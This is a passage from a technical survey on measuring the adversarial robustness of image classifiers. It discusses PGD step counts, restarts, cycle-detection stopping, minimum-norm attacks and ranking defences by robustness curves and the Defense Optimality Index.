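An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its later loss. Of the 42 encoders, seventeen lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. These included all eleven of the encoders with the highest drift, but only five of the eleven with the highest ten-step survival. Drift is therefore useful for choosing which encoders to test when computing time is limited, as the longer attack raised that time from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours. However, drift only helps to decide which models to test further, and nearly all of this evidence comes from undefended models.

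Accuracy is also a safer guide to convergence than average loss, because the average can go flat while a few pictures are still moving towards an error. In a small experiment in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves but substantially different robust accuracies. The step at which pictures were first misclassified separated the networks more clearly.

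### What restarts add

More steps help a run that is still making progress, but a run that has settled at a local maximum of the loss, where every small move lowers the loss, needs a new starting point. With restarts, the evaluator attacks each picture several times from random points in the box and counts the picture as broken if any run succeeds.

Suppose a single run breaks a certain picture with probability 1%. If the runs are independent, ten of them break it with probability just under 10%, a hundred with probability 63%, and a thousand almost certainly. So if the test set contains pictures like this one, restarts keep lowering the accuracy by small amounts long after the first few.

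Mądry and colleagues found little sign of such pictures. They ran PGD from 100,000 starts per picture and found local maxima that were far apart in the box but had similar final losses, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using gradients won't find much better maxima than PGD does. However, the study covered only a handful of pictures, and even similar losses can fall on both sides of the decision boundary, with most runs ending just short of an error and a few just past it.

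Results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network support that reading. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 steps per picture, and got 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test pictures, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true effect of the restarts could be noticeably smaller or larger than 4 points.

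The network would have passed the doubling test because its curve was flat in T. A flat curve means that longer runs from the same start don't help, but other starts might still find adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues mention that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts are especially useful against models trained for robustness, and describes a minimum-norm attack that draws each new start at half the distance of the best adversarial example so far.

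### A 2020 re-test of an ensemble defence

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tests Ensemble Diversity, an ensemble defence from 2019. This re-test, cited earlier as an example of a very loose bound, also shows how step size, number of steps and restarts affect an attack on a single model. The defence trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the classes other than the top one, so that an adversarial example for one network is less likely to fool the rest. The original evaluation reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01.

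Several things looked wrong before anyone ran a new attack. At ε = 0.02 the ensemble scored higher than a leading adversarially trained model, 30.4% against 27.8%, although it was not trained on adversarial examples. The evaluation listed many attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD. PGD also tended to do better when it started from the clean image than from a random point, although a random start should, if anything, help the attack.

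The random start probably did worse because of the attack settings. The attacks took 10 steps of ε/10, so αT was exactly ε. That was just enough for every pixel value to reach the limit from the clean picture, but only half of them could reach it from a random start. With a constant gradient, the values in a randomly started attack would end on average three quarters of the way to the limit.

The re-test used the original code and trained networks, and the changes appear to be cumulative:

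| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per picture | 7% |
| Different attack on the remaining pictures, 20 steps | 5% |
| Different attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

Increasing the step size removed 22 of the 48 points with no additional computation, and then increasing T removed another 16. If the evaluators had increased T first, the split would have been different, so these numbers do not measure the importance of each setting in general.

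Accuracy under PGD had converged in T at 10%, but repeated runs and the boundary-following attack described earlier reduced it to 0%. Convergence in T shows only that more steps no longer help one attack from its starting points. The robust accuracy can still be much lower.

Ensemble Diversity is now of historical interest, but researchers still run ten-step evaluations. Setting αT = ε is an easy mistake to repeat, because dividing ε by the number of steps seems a natural way to choose α.

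### Early-stopped attacks depend on T too

An attack that stops at the first error still needs a maximum number of steps, T, because the stopping rule ends only the successful runs. The others continue until they reach T, so the number of images counted as robust depends on T.

The step limit can matter even for an attack that stops early. *FUNN* (Vigouroux and Picard, 2018) tests a defence for handwritten digits (the MNIST set) that trains two networks against each other, one to perturb a picture and one to restore it, and builds a classifier on the second network's features. The attack is DeepFool, which stops once the label changes. With the usual limit of 50 steps, its ℓ∞ version fooled the defended classifier on 4.13% of the pictures, compared with 100% for an ordinary network of similar design. With 200 steps, it fooled the defended classifier on 89.20%.

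The ℓ2 version shows how a curve can look flat and then rise:

| DeepFool steps | ℓ∞ success | ℓ2 success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.13% | 0.54% |
| 200 | 89.20% | 1.35% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 15.25% |

Doubling the number of steps twice, from 50 to 200, raised ℓ2 success by less than one percentage point. An evaluator could reasonably have stopped there, but the longer run found more than ten times as many errors.

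DeepFool has no ε, so more steps also allow larger changes. The average ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations grew from 0.0075 at 50 steps to 0.73 at 1,000, and Vigouroux and Picard note that the ℓ∞ changes were already large at 50 steps. The 89% therefore does not prove that the classifier fails at any particular small ε. The evaluator would have to sort the successes by size to find that out.

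Vigouroux and Picard compared their defence with an earlier one, MagNet, at 50 steps of ℓ∞ DeepFool. The attack succeeded on 0.6% of pictures for MagNet and 4.13% for theirs. These results don't show which defence is stronger, because the success rate can rise from 4% to 89% when the step limit is raised.

### Which stopping rules are safe

Stopping an attack early does not change any-iterate accuracy if the skipped steps could not have changed the picture's score. Two stopping rules meet this condition, but several common ones do not.

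| The attack stops when | Accuracy compared with running all T steps |
|---|---|
| the classifier makes its first error | the same |
| the attack returns to an earlier picture and must repeat itself | the same, under conditions given below |
| the loss has not risen for some number of steps | the same or higher |
| it reaches a low cap on steps | the same or higher |

Stopping at the first error is safe, as the previous section explained. Stopping is also safe once the attack is bound to repeat itself, because the classifier has already got every remaining picture right. Stopping when the loss stalls is riskier, because further steps would produce unchecked pictures that the classifier might get wrong. A low cap on the number of steps carries this risk most clearly, and the ViT-B/16 curve shows how many errors it can miss.

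Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that Croce and Hein developed for AutoAttack, halves its step size when progress stalls and continues the run. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) uses the same rule and describes it. The step size starts at 2ε, and the attack reviews its progress at checkpoints fixed in advance. It halves the step size if the loss rose on too small a share of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if neither the step size nor the best loss so far has changed since then.

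Another approach spreads a limited total of steps unevenly over the pictures. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that giving every picture the same number is wasteful, and assigns a lower priority to those that seem hard to attack. This can break more pictures with the same total number of steps. But a picture that gets few steps because it looked hard might have broken in a longer run, yet it is counted as robust. If one defence produces more pictures that take many steps to break than another does, this approach favours that defence.

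### Stopping at a proven cycle

Stopping an attack once the model makes an error saves little time when testing a strong defence, because most runs never cause one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to end many of those runs early without changing the result.

In the previous section's single-pixel example, the attack went to 105 and then alternated between 108 and 103. This time, the classifier is right at every permitted value. The fourth step returns the pixel to 108, where it was after the second. The attack went from 108 to 103 before, so it will do so again, and the remaining 996 steps of a 1,000-step run can only repeat these two values.

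The procedure follows directly from this:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step.
3. If the classifier is now wrong, stop and count the picture as broken.
4. If the perturbation has occurred before, stop and count the picture as having survived.
5. Otherwise, record the perturbation and go back to step 2, up to T steps.

Plain PGD computes the next picture from the current one alone, so xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ) for some fixed function F. If the picture at step j equals the one at an earlier step i, then applying F to both gives xⱼ₊₁ = xᵢ₊₁, applying it again gives xⱼ₊₂ = xᵢ₊₂, and so on. From step j on, the attack can only revisit the pictures from step i to step j − 1, and the classifier got all of those right.

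Repeats are common because a fixed step size limits each pixel to a few values. With steps of ε/4 from the clean picture, each pixel can have only nine offsets, from −ε to ε. When the highest loss lies beyond the edge of the box, the attack steps out, the projection pulls it back, and it often ends up alternating between two pictures. An attack that stays in one corner, as in the earlier two-pixel example, has a cycle of length one. Doldo and colleagues also saw longer cycles, more often on the small CIFAR pictures than on ImageNet.

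They tested twelve robust models from RobustBench with T = 1,000 and α = ε/4. Accuracy with and without cycle detection agreed to two decimals for every model. The reduction in the total number of steps varied a great deal:

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% for one, 90% to 92% for the other four |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% for two, about 96% for the other two |

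For most models, a surviving picture took between about 35 and 100 steps on average before it began to repeat. On two of the CIFAR-100 models, the typical surviving picture did not repeat within 1,000 steps, so the method saved almost no steps there, but running times were at most 2% longer. Broken pictures typically needed only two or three steps on all twelve models.

#### Whether the result equals standard PGD

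Doldo and colleagues say that their method gives exactly the same robust accuracy as standard PGD, which is true only if standard PGD means PGD with any-iterate scoring. Their procedure counts a picture as broken as soon as the model misclassifies it, whereas the library versions described in the previous section return the last picture, which the model may classify correctly even if it misclassified an earlier one.

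Judging by the paper's step counts, its PGD baseline almost certainly stopped at the first error as well, so the equal accuracies it reports are both any-iterate results. For the first ImageNet model, accuracy was 77.48% before the attack and 58.15% after it, which means that about 29,075 of the 50,000 test pictures survived the attack and 9,665 were broken by it. Running 1,000 steps on each survivor and the reported average of 3.61 on each broken picture gives 29.11 million steps, which matches the paper's figure for PGD without cycle detection. Running all 1,000 steps on every correctly classified picture would have taken 38.74 million. Against library PGD, the saving would be larger, about 93% instead of 91%, but the accuracies could differ.

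Cycles also show how arbitrary last-iterate scoring can be. If a run alternates between two images and the classifier is wrong on only one of them, the input might count as robust with T = 1,000 steps and as broken with T = 1,001.

#### When the proof holds

The argument needs F to be the same at every step, which puts three conditions on the attack and the model.

- **A fixed step size.** If the attack shortens its steps, as Auto-PGD does, it can leave an earlier picture by a different route.
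- **No momentum.** Some attacks mix earlier gradients into the current step. The next picture then depends on the path so far, and returning to one picture is not enough to force a repeat.
- **Deterministic gradients.** A defence that draws new random numbers on each pass can give the same picture a different gradient, and even a different label. Small numerical differences between runs on a GPU can have a similar effect.

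The match must also be exact. Doldo and colleagues save memory and time by storing a short code for each perturbation instead of the perturbation itself, so two different perturbations could in principle share a code and be mistaken for a match. To rule this out, an evaluator can run the attack through the supposed cycle once more and compare the full images.

Once an attack is proven to be in a cycle, continuing that run will find nothing new, but a run from another starting point may still lead to an error. The steps saved by stopping early can be used to try one. In a second experiment with a limit of 500 steps per picture, Doldo and colleagues moved the attack to a new random point whenever a cycle appeared. On the five CIFAR models with substantial savings, accuracy fell by a further 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the attack used nearly all of the steps that cycle detection had saved.

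## Comparing defences at the same perturbation size

As the two-pixel example showed, fixed-step and early-stopped PGD can have the same ε and still change a picture by different amounts. A long enough fixed-step run almost always pushes at least one pixel value to the edge of the permitted box, so its ℓ∞ perturbation size is ε for nearly every picture, whatever the classifier. With early stopping, the size depends on how soon the classifier fails, so weaker defences get smaller perturbations.

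Suppose the same early-stopped attack, with the same ε, breaks every picture on two defences, with an average perturbation of 2/255 on one and 6/255 on the other. The defence with 6/255 needed larger changes before it failed. A reader who mistakes these averages for settings might think that it faced an attack three times as strong.

### A cap, an average and a target size

In a paper, "perturbations of 8/255" may mean that no picture changed by more than 8/255, that the pictures changed by 8/255 on average, or that the attack increased each change until it reached 8/255.

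Only a cap on the change to each picture matches the definition of robust accuracy. Suppose an attack breaks all four pictures in a test set with changes of 2, 2, 2 and 26 levels. The average change is 8 levels and the accuracy is 0%. Under a cap of 8 levels, the last picture doesn't count as broken, so the accuracy is 25%.

An attack that grows the perturbation up to a target size is equivalent to a capped attack if it also stops at the first error. If it always continues to the target, scoring only the last iterate can miss errors at smaller sizes. The attack can also overshoot a target between 6 and 9 levels if it moves in steps of 3, so it has to shorten the last step or the evaluator has to discard the result.

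Attacks that don't limit their perturbations to ε need a rule for scoring their output at a given ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses the clean image for scoring if the attack's perturbation is larger than ε. At ε = 8/255, an adversarial example with a perturbation of size 9/255 therefore counts as a failed attack, unless the classifier also gets the clean image wrong.

An attack's perturbations can be much smaller than the cap allows. *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection A Game Theory Perspective* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) studies ways to alter photographs so that a network cannot recognise the person in them. It caps the ℓ2 length of every change at 1,000, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Two of its attacks, DeepFool and GAMAN, each lowered GoogleNet's recognition rate from 87.8% to 0.0%. DeepFool stops early, and its perturbations had an average length of at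 most 100. GAMAN, which the paper introduces, always takes 100 steps, enough to reach the cap on most photographs.

The cap and the recognition rate were the same, but the typical perturbation sizes differed by a factor of about ten. This difference mattered when the photographs were converted to ordinary image files, which meant resizing them and rounding every value to a whole level. Recognition returned to 51.8% for DeepFool's photographs but only to 4.0% for GAMAN's. Oh and colleagues attribute DeepFool's fragility to early stopping, which leaves the picture just past the decision boundary. Rounding may also remove much of such a small change, since a length of 100 spread evenly over the network's 150,528 input values is about a quarter of a level for each.

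This experiment compares attacks on undefended networks, but its lesson also applies to defences. A table that lists only the cap does not show how much change each classifier needed, and one that lists only average sizes does not show the accuracy at any particular ε.

### The size at the first error is not the smallest size

An early-stopped attack returns the first error on its path. The smallest perturbation that causes an error may be shorter, for two reasons.

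The step size affects the perturbation size at which an early-stopping attack stops. Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong once the perturbation reaches 3.2/255 in the direction of the attack. With steps of 2/255, the classifier is still right at 2/255, so the attack stops at 4/255. With steps of 0.5/255, it stops at 3.5/255. In general, an attack that moves in a straight line stops at the true distance rounded up to the next multiple of its step size.

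A difference in step size can reverse a ranking. If one evaluator uses steps of 2/255 on a defence that fails at 3.2/255, and another uses steps of 0.5/255 on a defence that fails at 3.4/255, the first reports 4/255 and the second reports 3.5/255, so the weaker defence appears stronger.

A short binary search removes most of the rounding. The classifier is right at 2 levels and wrong at 4, so the attack tests 3 (right), then 3.5 (wrong), 3.25 (wrong) and 3.125 (right). These four forward passes reduce the reported size from 4 to 3.25 levels. However, the search only looks along the line between the two pictures, so it would miss any closer error in a different direction.

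Random starts cause a further problem in the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 8/255, the largest of the 3,072 random changes to a CIFAR-10 picture averages about 7.997 levels before the attack takes its first step (ignoring values near black or white, which have less room to change). The size at the first error is therefore close to 8/255 for every picture and classifier. An evaluator who wants to report ℓ∞ sizes has to start from the clean picture or shrink the change afterwards.

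### Averaging only the successful attacks

Even with accurate sizes, the average can mislead if some attacks fail. A failed attack has no perturbation size to report, so evaluators often leave it out. Suppose an evaluator attacks two defences on the same five pictures, with a cap of 1.2 in some norm:

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | no error found | no error found | 0.30 |
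| Defence B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

A does exactly as well as B on the first three pictures and better on the last two. B's mean still makes it look almost twice as robust, because A's mean leaves out the two pictures on which A did best. If the developers of B improved it until it matched A, its reported mean would fall from 0.56 to 0.30.

A better attack can distort the average in the same way. If an attack on B failed on the last two pictures, the average would be 0.30, and a stronger attack that also broke those two would raise it to 0.56. Under any-iterate scoring, adding successful attacks can only lower accuracy, but it can raise the average size of the successful perturbations. That average rose in Vigouroux and Picard's longer DeepFool runs. The bias is small when nearly every attack succeeds, as with the average sizes that Sanyal and colleagues report.

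To fix this, the evaluator should count every failed attack as larger than any size tested, and every picture that the classifier gets wrong without an attack as zero. The mean is then undefined, because failed attacks have no exact size, but the median can still be computed as long as at least half the pictures break. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* follows this rule, setting failures to infinity, so its medians give the size at which the attack breaks half of the test pictures.

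A's and B's distances both have a median of 0.4. Comparing medians therefore removes the false lead for B, but it also misses A's real advantage, which appears only at the upper end of the distribution, on pictures 4 and 5.

### From distances to a robustness curve

A robustness curve keeps all the distances. Let dᵢ be the smallest perturbation size at which the attack found an error on picture i, with zero for clean errors and infinity for failures. For n pictures, the accuracy at any ε is

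ρ(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ dᵢ > ε ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula just counts the pictures whose nearest known error lies outside the budget. For the two defences above, it gives:

| ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Defence B | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

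The curves are identical up to ε = 0.9, and above that A's accuracy is higher. Each curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows. Every point on a measured curve is only an upper bound on the robust accuracy at that ε. The formula holds only up to the attack's cap, because nobody has tested whether A's remaining pictures break beyond ε = 1.2.

### How a minimum-norm attack searches

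Minimum-norm attacks produce the distances dᵢ directly. The Fast Minimum-norm attack, or FMN, works much like PGD, except that it adjusts ε after every step to bring the search closer to the decision boundary. Its loss L is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so L is negative when the classifier is wrong. The attack starts from the clean picture with ε = 0 and then repeats the following steps:

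1. It classifies the current picture and computes the gradient of L.
2. If the classifier is right and the attack has found no error so far, it estimates the distance to the boundary by assuming that L keeps falling at its present rate. It sets ε to the current perturbation size plus that distance.
3. If the classifier is right but the attack has found an error before, ε was probably slightly too small, so the attack multiplies it by 1 + γ, where γ is a small number.
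4. If the classifier is wrong, the attack keeps the picture if it is the closest error so far. It then multiplies ε by 1 − γ, or sets it to the size of the closest error if that is smaller.
5. It moves the picture in the direction that lowers L, projects the change to a size of at most ε, and clips the values to the valid range.

Both γ and the step size shrink during the run, so the search becomes finer. At the end, the attack returns the closest misclassified input it has kept.

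The estimate in step 2 is L divided by the size of its gradient. For ℓ∞ attacks, that size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, because every pixel can move at once. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the margin is 11 and the gradient entries are −1 and 1, so the estimate is 11/2 = 5.5. This equals the smallest change that reaches the boundary. On a curved loss surface, the estimate is only a first guess.

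Suppose the true distance is 3.2 levels and the first estimate is 4.0. For simplicity, assume that each step moves the picture all the way to the current limit and that γ shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.07.

| Perturbation before the step | Classifier | Change to ε | New ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | straight-line estimate | 4.00 |
| 4.00 | wrong | reduce by 30% | 2.80 |
| 2.80 | right | increase by 20% | 3.36 |
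| 3.36 | wrong | reduce by 10% | 3.02 |
| 3.02 | right | increase by 7% | 3.24 |

At the next check the classifier is wrong at 3.24, so the closest error found so far is within 0.04 levels of the boundary. A real attack changes direction as well as size, and crossing the boundary back and forth lets it move along the boundary to closer errors.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) introduced an earlier attack, DDN, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. It works on a similar principle but only for the ℓ2 norm. DDN starts with a perturbation length of 1 and takes gradient steps of fixed length. It multiplies the perturbation length by 1 − γ when the model misclassifies the perturbed input and by 1 + γ otherwise, then rescales the perturbation to exactly that length, whereas FMN allows shorter ones. One increase and one decrease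 multiply the length by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², slightly less than 1, so an attack that keeps alternating across the boundary gradually tries smaller sizes.

At each step, the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack approximates the classifier as linear, calculates where the decision boundary would be, and moves towards the nearest point on it. It does not adjust ε. Each step needs the gradient for every class, so it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

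The distances from these attacks can differ enough to change a ranking. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* reports median ℓ2 distances for two networks that classify handwritten digits, one trained on ℓ2 attacks and one trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes. Each attack used the same settings on every picture:

| Attack | Network trained on ℓ2 attacks | Network trained against ℓ∞ changes |
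|---|---|---|
| FAB | 2.81 | 16.30 |
| FMN | 2.61 | 1.56 |
| DDN | 2.62 | 1.15 |

By FAB's distances, the network trained against ℓ∞ changes is almost six times as robust as the other. DDN found much closer errors on that network, and by its distances the network is less than half as robust as the other. As with accuracies under attack, the lower figures are the better estimates. Choosing settings separately for each picture lowered FAB's median distance on this network from 16.30 to 2.97, but DDN's also fell, to 0.79. A robustness curve avoids choosing a single ε, but it still depends on the attack.

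### Building the same curve with PGD

An evaluator who prefers PGD can run the binary search on ε from *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* separately for each picture. For example, if the search covers 0 to 16 levels (a level is 1/255) and PGD fails at 8, succeeds at 12, succeeds at 10 and fails at 9, the picture's distance is 10 in whole levels. At 20 steps per run, this takes 80 steps, and halving the interval again takes another run. If PGD succeeds at 12 levels but changes the picture by only 11, the search can use 11 as its new upper bound.

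The binary search assumes that if PGD fails at one size, there is no error at any smaller size. A weak run can break this assumption. For example, if PGD searches with ε = 8/255 and misses an error at 5/255, the binary search moves up and never tries a size below 8/255 again. The final distance is still a valid upper bound, but it is loose. The step size also has to change with ε, for the reasons in the previous section.

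A simpler alternative is to run PGD on all the pictures at several fixed sizes, say every 2/255 up to 16/255. Any picture broken at 4/255 is also broken at 6/255, because the larger box contains the same adversarial example. The evaluator should therefore carry each success forward to all larger sizes before calculating the accuracy. If the uncorrected accuracy rises from one size to a larger one, the attack has failed at the larger size on some pictures it broke at the smaller size, and its settings need checking.

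### Early comparisons with whole curves

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used curves to compare 16 defences under 15 attacks, at a time when most papers reported accuracy at one ε or a median distance. For each defence, it plotted accuracy against ε with the number of steps or queries fixed, and accuracy against the number of steps or queries with ε fixed at 8/255 for ℓ∞ or 1.0 for ℓ2.

The benchmark treats a defence whose accuracy falls to 0% after 100 attack steps as more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to 0% after 10. But both have a robust accuracy of zero, so the curve of accuracy against number of steps is better used to check whether the attack has converged.

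The curves over ε showed that the ranking of defences can change with perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark compared the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with TRADES, a later variant. At ε = 8/255, under an attack almost identical to PGD, TRADES had an accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 48.3% for the older method. TRADES was still ahead at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but behind at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255).

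The order of the defences at 38 levels probably doesn't matter. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, judged from examples that changes to CIFAR-10 pictures become visible above 16/255, and that a person can no longer recognise the class above 30/255. Past that point, we can't assume that a perturbation leaves the true label intact, so high accuracy is not clearly desirable.

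Two other defences in the same benchmark also swap rank as the perturbation size changes, this time at sizes that matter. One adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions, and the other trains for provable robustness at a perturbation size of 2/255.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 86.1% | 23.5% | 0.018 (about 4.6 levels) |
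| Provable training | 66.3% | 34.3% | 0.016 (about 4.1 levels) |

The noise defence does better on clean accuracy and median distance but worse at a perturbation size of 8/255. Its figures are rough because its outputs are random, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that the accuracy curves really do cross somewhere below 8/255.

Crossings like this are expected. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so an adversarially trained network starts below an undefended one at ε = 0 and overtakes it as ε grows. A comparison has to establish where the curves cross and whether perturbation sizes on both sides of that point matter for the intended use.

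### Thirty models under four norms

*Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, applies this approach to 20 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues measured a curve for each model in four norms, using 1,000 test images. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they used ℓ0, which counts how many values change, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

The initial pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε for each picture. Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per run. Further versions targeted each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and attacks that allowed random restarts were also run with five of them. The attack frontier is the curve drawn from the shortest distance that any of these runs found for each picture. It is the lowest curve that the pool can produce for a given model.

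Running the whole pool on each new defence would take many queries, so they selected smaller sets of attacks with total limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. They started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack moved the combined curve furthest toward the frontier per added query, as measured by an index from AttackBench. They selected the sets using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13.

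On those 13 models, the 12,000-query sets generally matched or beat AutoAttack:

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a curve at least as close to the frontier | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models with accuracy at least as low at the standard ε | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average reduction in accuracy at the standard ε | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | −0.2 points |

In ℓ∞, the norm in which most defences are trained, AutoAttack was therefore still slightly stronger at the standard ε. The comparison of whole curves is also indirect, because AutoAttack works at one ε at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. In ℓ∞ the average difference in closeness to the frontier was only about a third of a percentage point, and part of that could come from this interpolation.

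#### Curves that cross and ranks that move

The clearest reported change of order as ε grows is between two CIFAR-10 models attacked in ℓ2. C19, trained on ℓ∞ attacks, leads C9, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, by 70.3% to 58.9% at the standard ε of 0.5. C9 overtakes C19 at some larger ε, which a public ranking at 0.5 would not show.

They also show one pair of ℓ∞ defences on ImageNet whose order changes only beyond the standard ε of 4/255, and describe it as the only such case they observed. Their tables imply that other ℓ∞ curves also cross. For example, I3 is more accurate than I10 at 4/255 (54.1% against 53.1%), but I10 has a clearly larger area under its curve, which is possible only if I10 is more accurate at some other size.

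Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes ε to see how much the ranks depend on ε. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places over the range. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. At the smallest sizes the models rank almost as they do by clean accuracy, and at the largest nearly every model's accuracy is near zero, so a few pictures can move a model several places. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error is again up to about 1.6 points. The gap between C19 and C9 is much larger than that, but at 4/255 I3 leads I9, another ImageNet model, by 0.1 points, or one picture.

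A curve can also save computation when a new defence is clearly weaker than an old one. In one example, the ℓ∞ curve of C9 after 4,000 queries lies below the curve of C6 after 12,000 at every perturbation size. More queries can only lower the curve of C9, so an evaluator could reject C9 without running the remaining queries. A stronger attack could still lower the curve of C6, so the evidence doesn't establish Scionis and colleagues' conclusion that C9 is less robust than C6.

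### The Defense Optimality Index

When the curves cross, the ranking of the models depends on ε. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking them by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing one ε. For each picture, they take the longest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances define the defence frontier, the curve of a hypothetical model that matches the best real model for each picture. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier, so a model that matched the best result on every picture would score 100%.

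The area has a simple meaning. A picture with distance dᵢ adds 1/n to the height of the curve from ε = 0 to ε = dᵢ, and nothing after that, so it adds dᵢ/n to the area. The whole area is therefore the average distance, and

DOI = Σᵢ dᵢ(model) / Σᵢ maxₘ dᵢ(m)

where m runs over all the models in the pool. This average doesn't have the bias described earlier, as long as the attacks find an error for every picture and the evaluator counts clean errors as zero.

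The DOI can rank models very differently from the accuracy at one ε. These are some of the ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10, with ranks among all 20 models:

| Model | Trained on | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C2 | ℓ2 | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 13 | 54.2% | 16 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
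| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8 rises from fourteenth place to third. On average, its errors lie about 24% further from the clean pictures than C19's, although its accuracy at 0.5 is 8 points lower.

A model's rank also depends on the norm. C6 ranks 1st in ℓ∞ but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. C8 is in the top three in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but ranks 16th in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, rank depends less on the norm, and the same three models are near the top in all four norms.

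The ranking of the models changed little with the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, it was the same after 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. More of the same attacks would therefore probably not change the ranking, but attacks outside the pool might.

#### What the index depends on

A defence's DOI depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose defence D fails at exactly 0.5 on each of the five pictures used earlier, and defence B fails at the same distances as before: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0. The frontier distances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, which total 3.4. B's DOI is 2.8/3.4, or 82%, and D's is 2.5/3.4, or 74%. Adding a third defence that reaches 2.0 on the first picture and only 0.1 on the others raises the frontier total to 4.9. The scores of B and D then drop to 57% and 51%, although neither defence has changed.

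Adding a model to the pool can change every score but not the order of the models already there, such as B and D, because every model's area is divided by the same number. Scores from different pools are not comparable, so Scionis and colleagues fixed and released their reference pool.

The choice of attacks matters more, because it can also change the order. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't reliable for defences that mask gradients. Such a defence would get a DOI that is too high, and its overestimated distances could also raise the frontier, which would lower every other model's score.

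Another problem, which better attacks would not solve, is that an average of distances gives an extra 0.1 the same weight at any size, whether or not anyone expects an attacker to make changes that large. Suppose a defence only has to withstand changes up to 0.45. At that size, D classifies every picture correctly and B only 40% of them, yet B ranks first on the DOI because two of its errors occur only at 0.9 and 1.0.

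The index has no stated upper limit on perturbation size, and the area extends until the frontier reaches zero, when the last picture breaks on the model that protects it best. Five years earlier, Bouniot and colleagues had proposed a similar score with a limit chosen in advance. They average the accuracy over all sizes from zero to either 16/255, where they judged that the changes become visible, or 30/255, where they judged that the class becomes unrecognisable. With a limit of 0.45, the same kind of score is 80% for B and 100% for D, which reverses their order.

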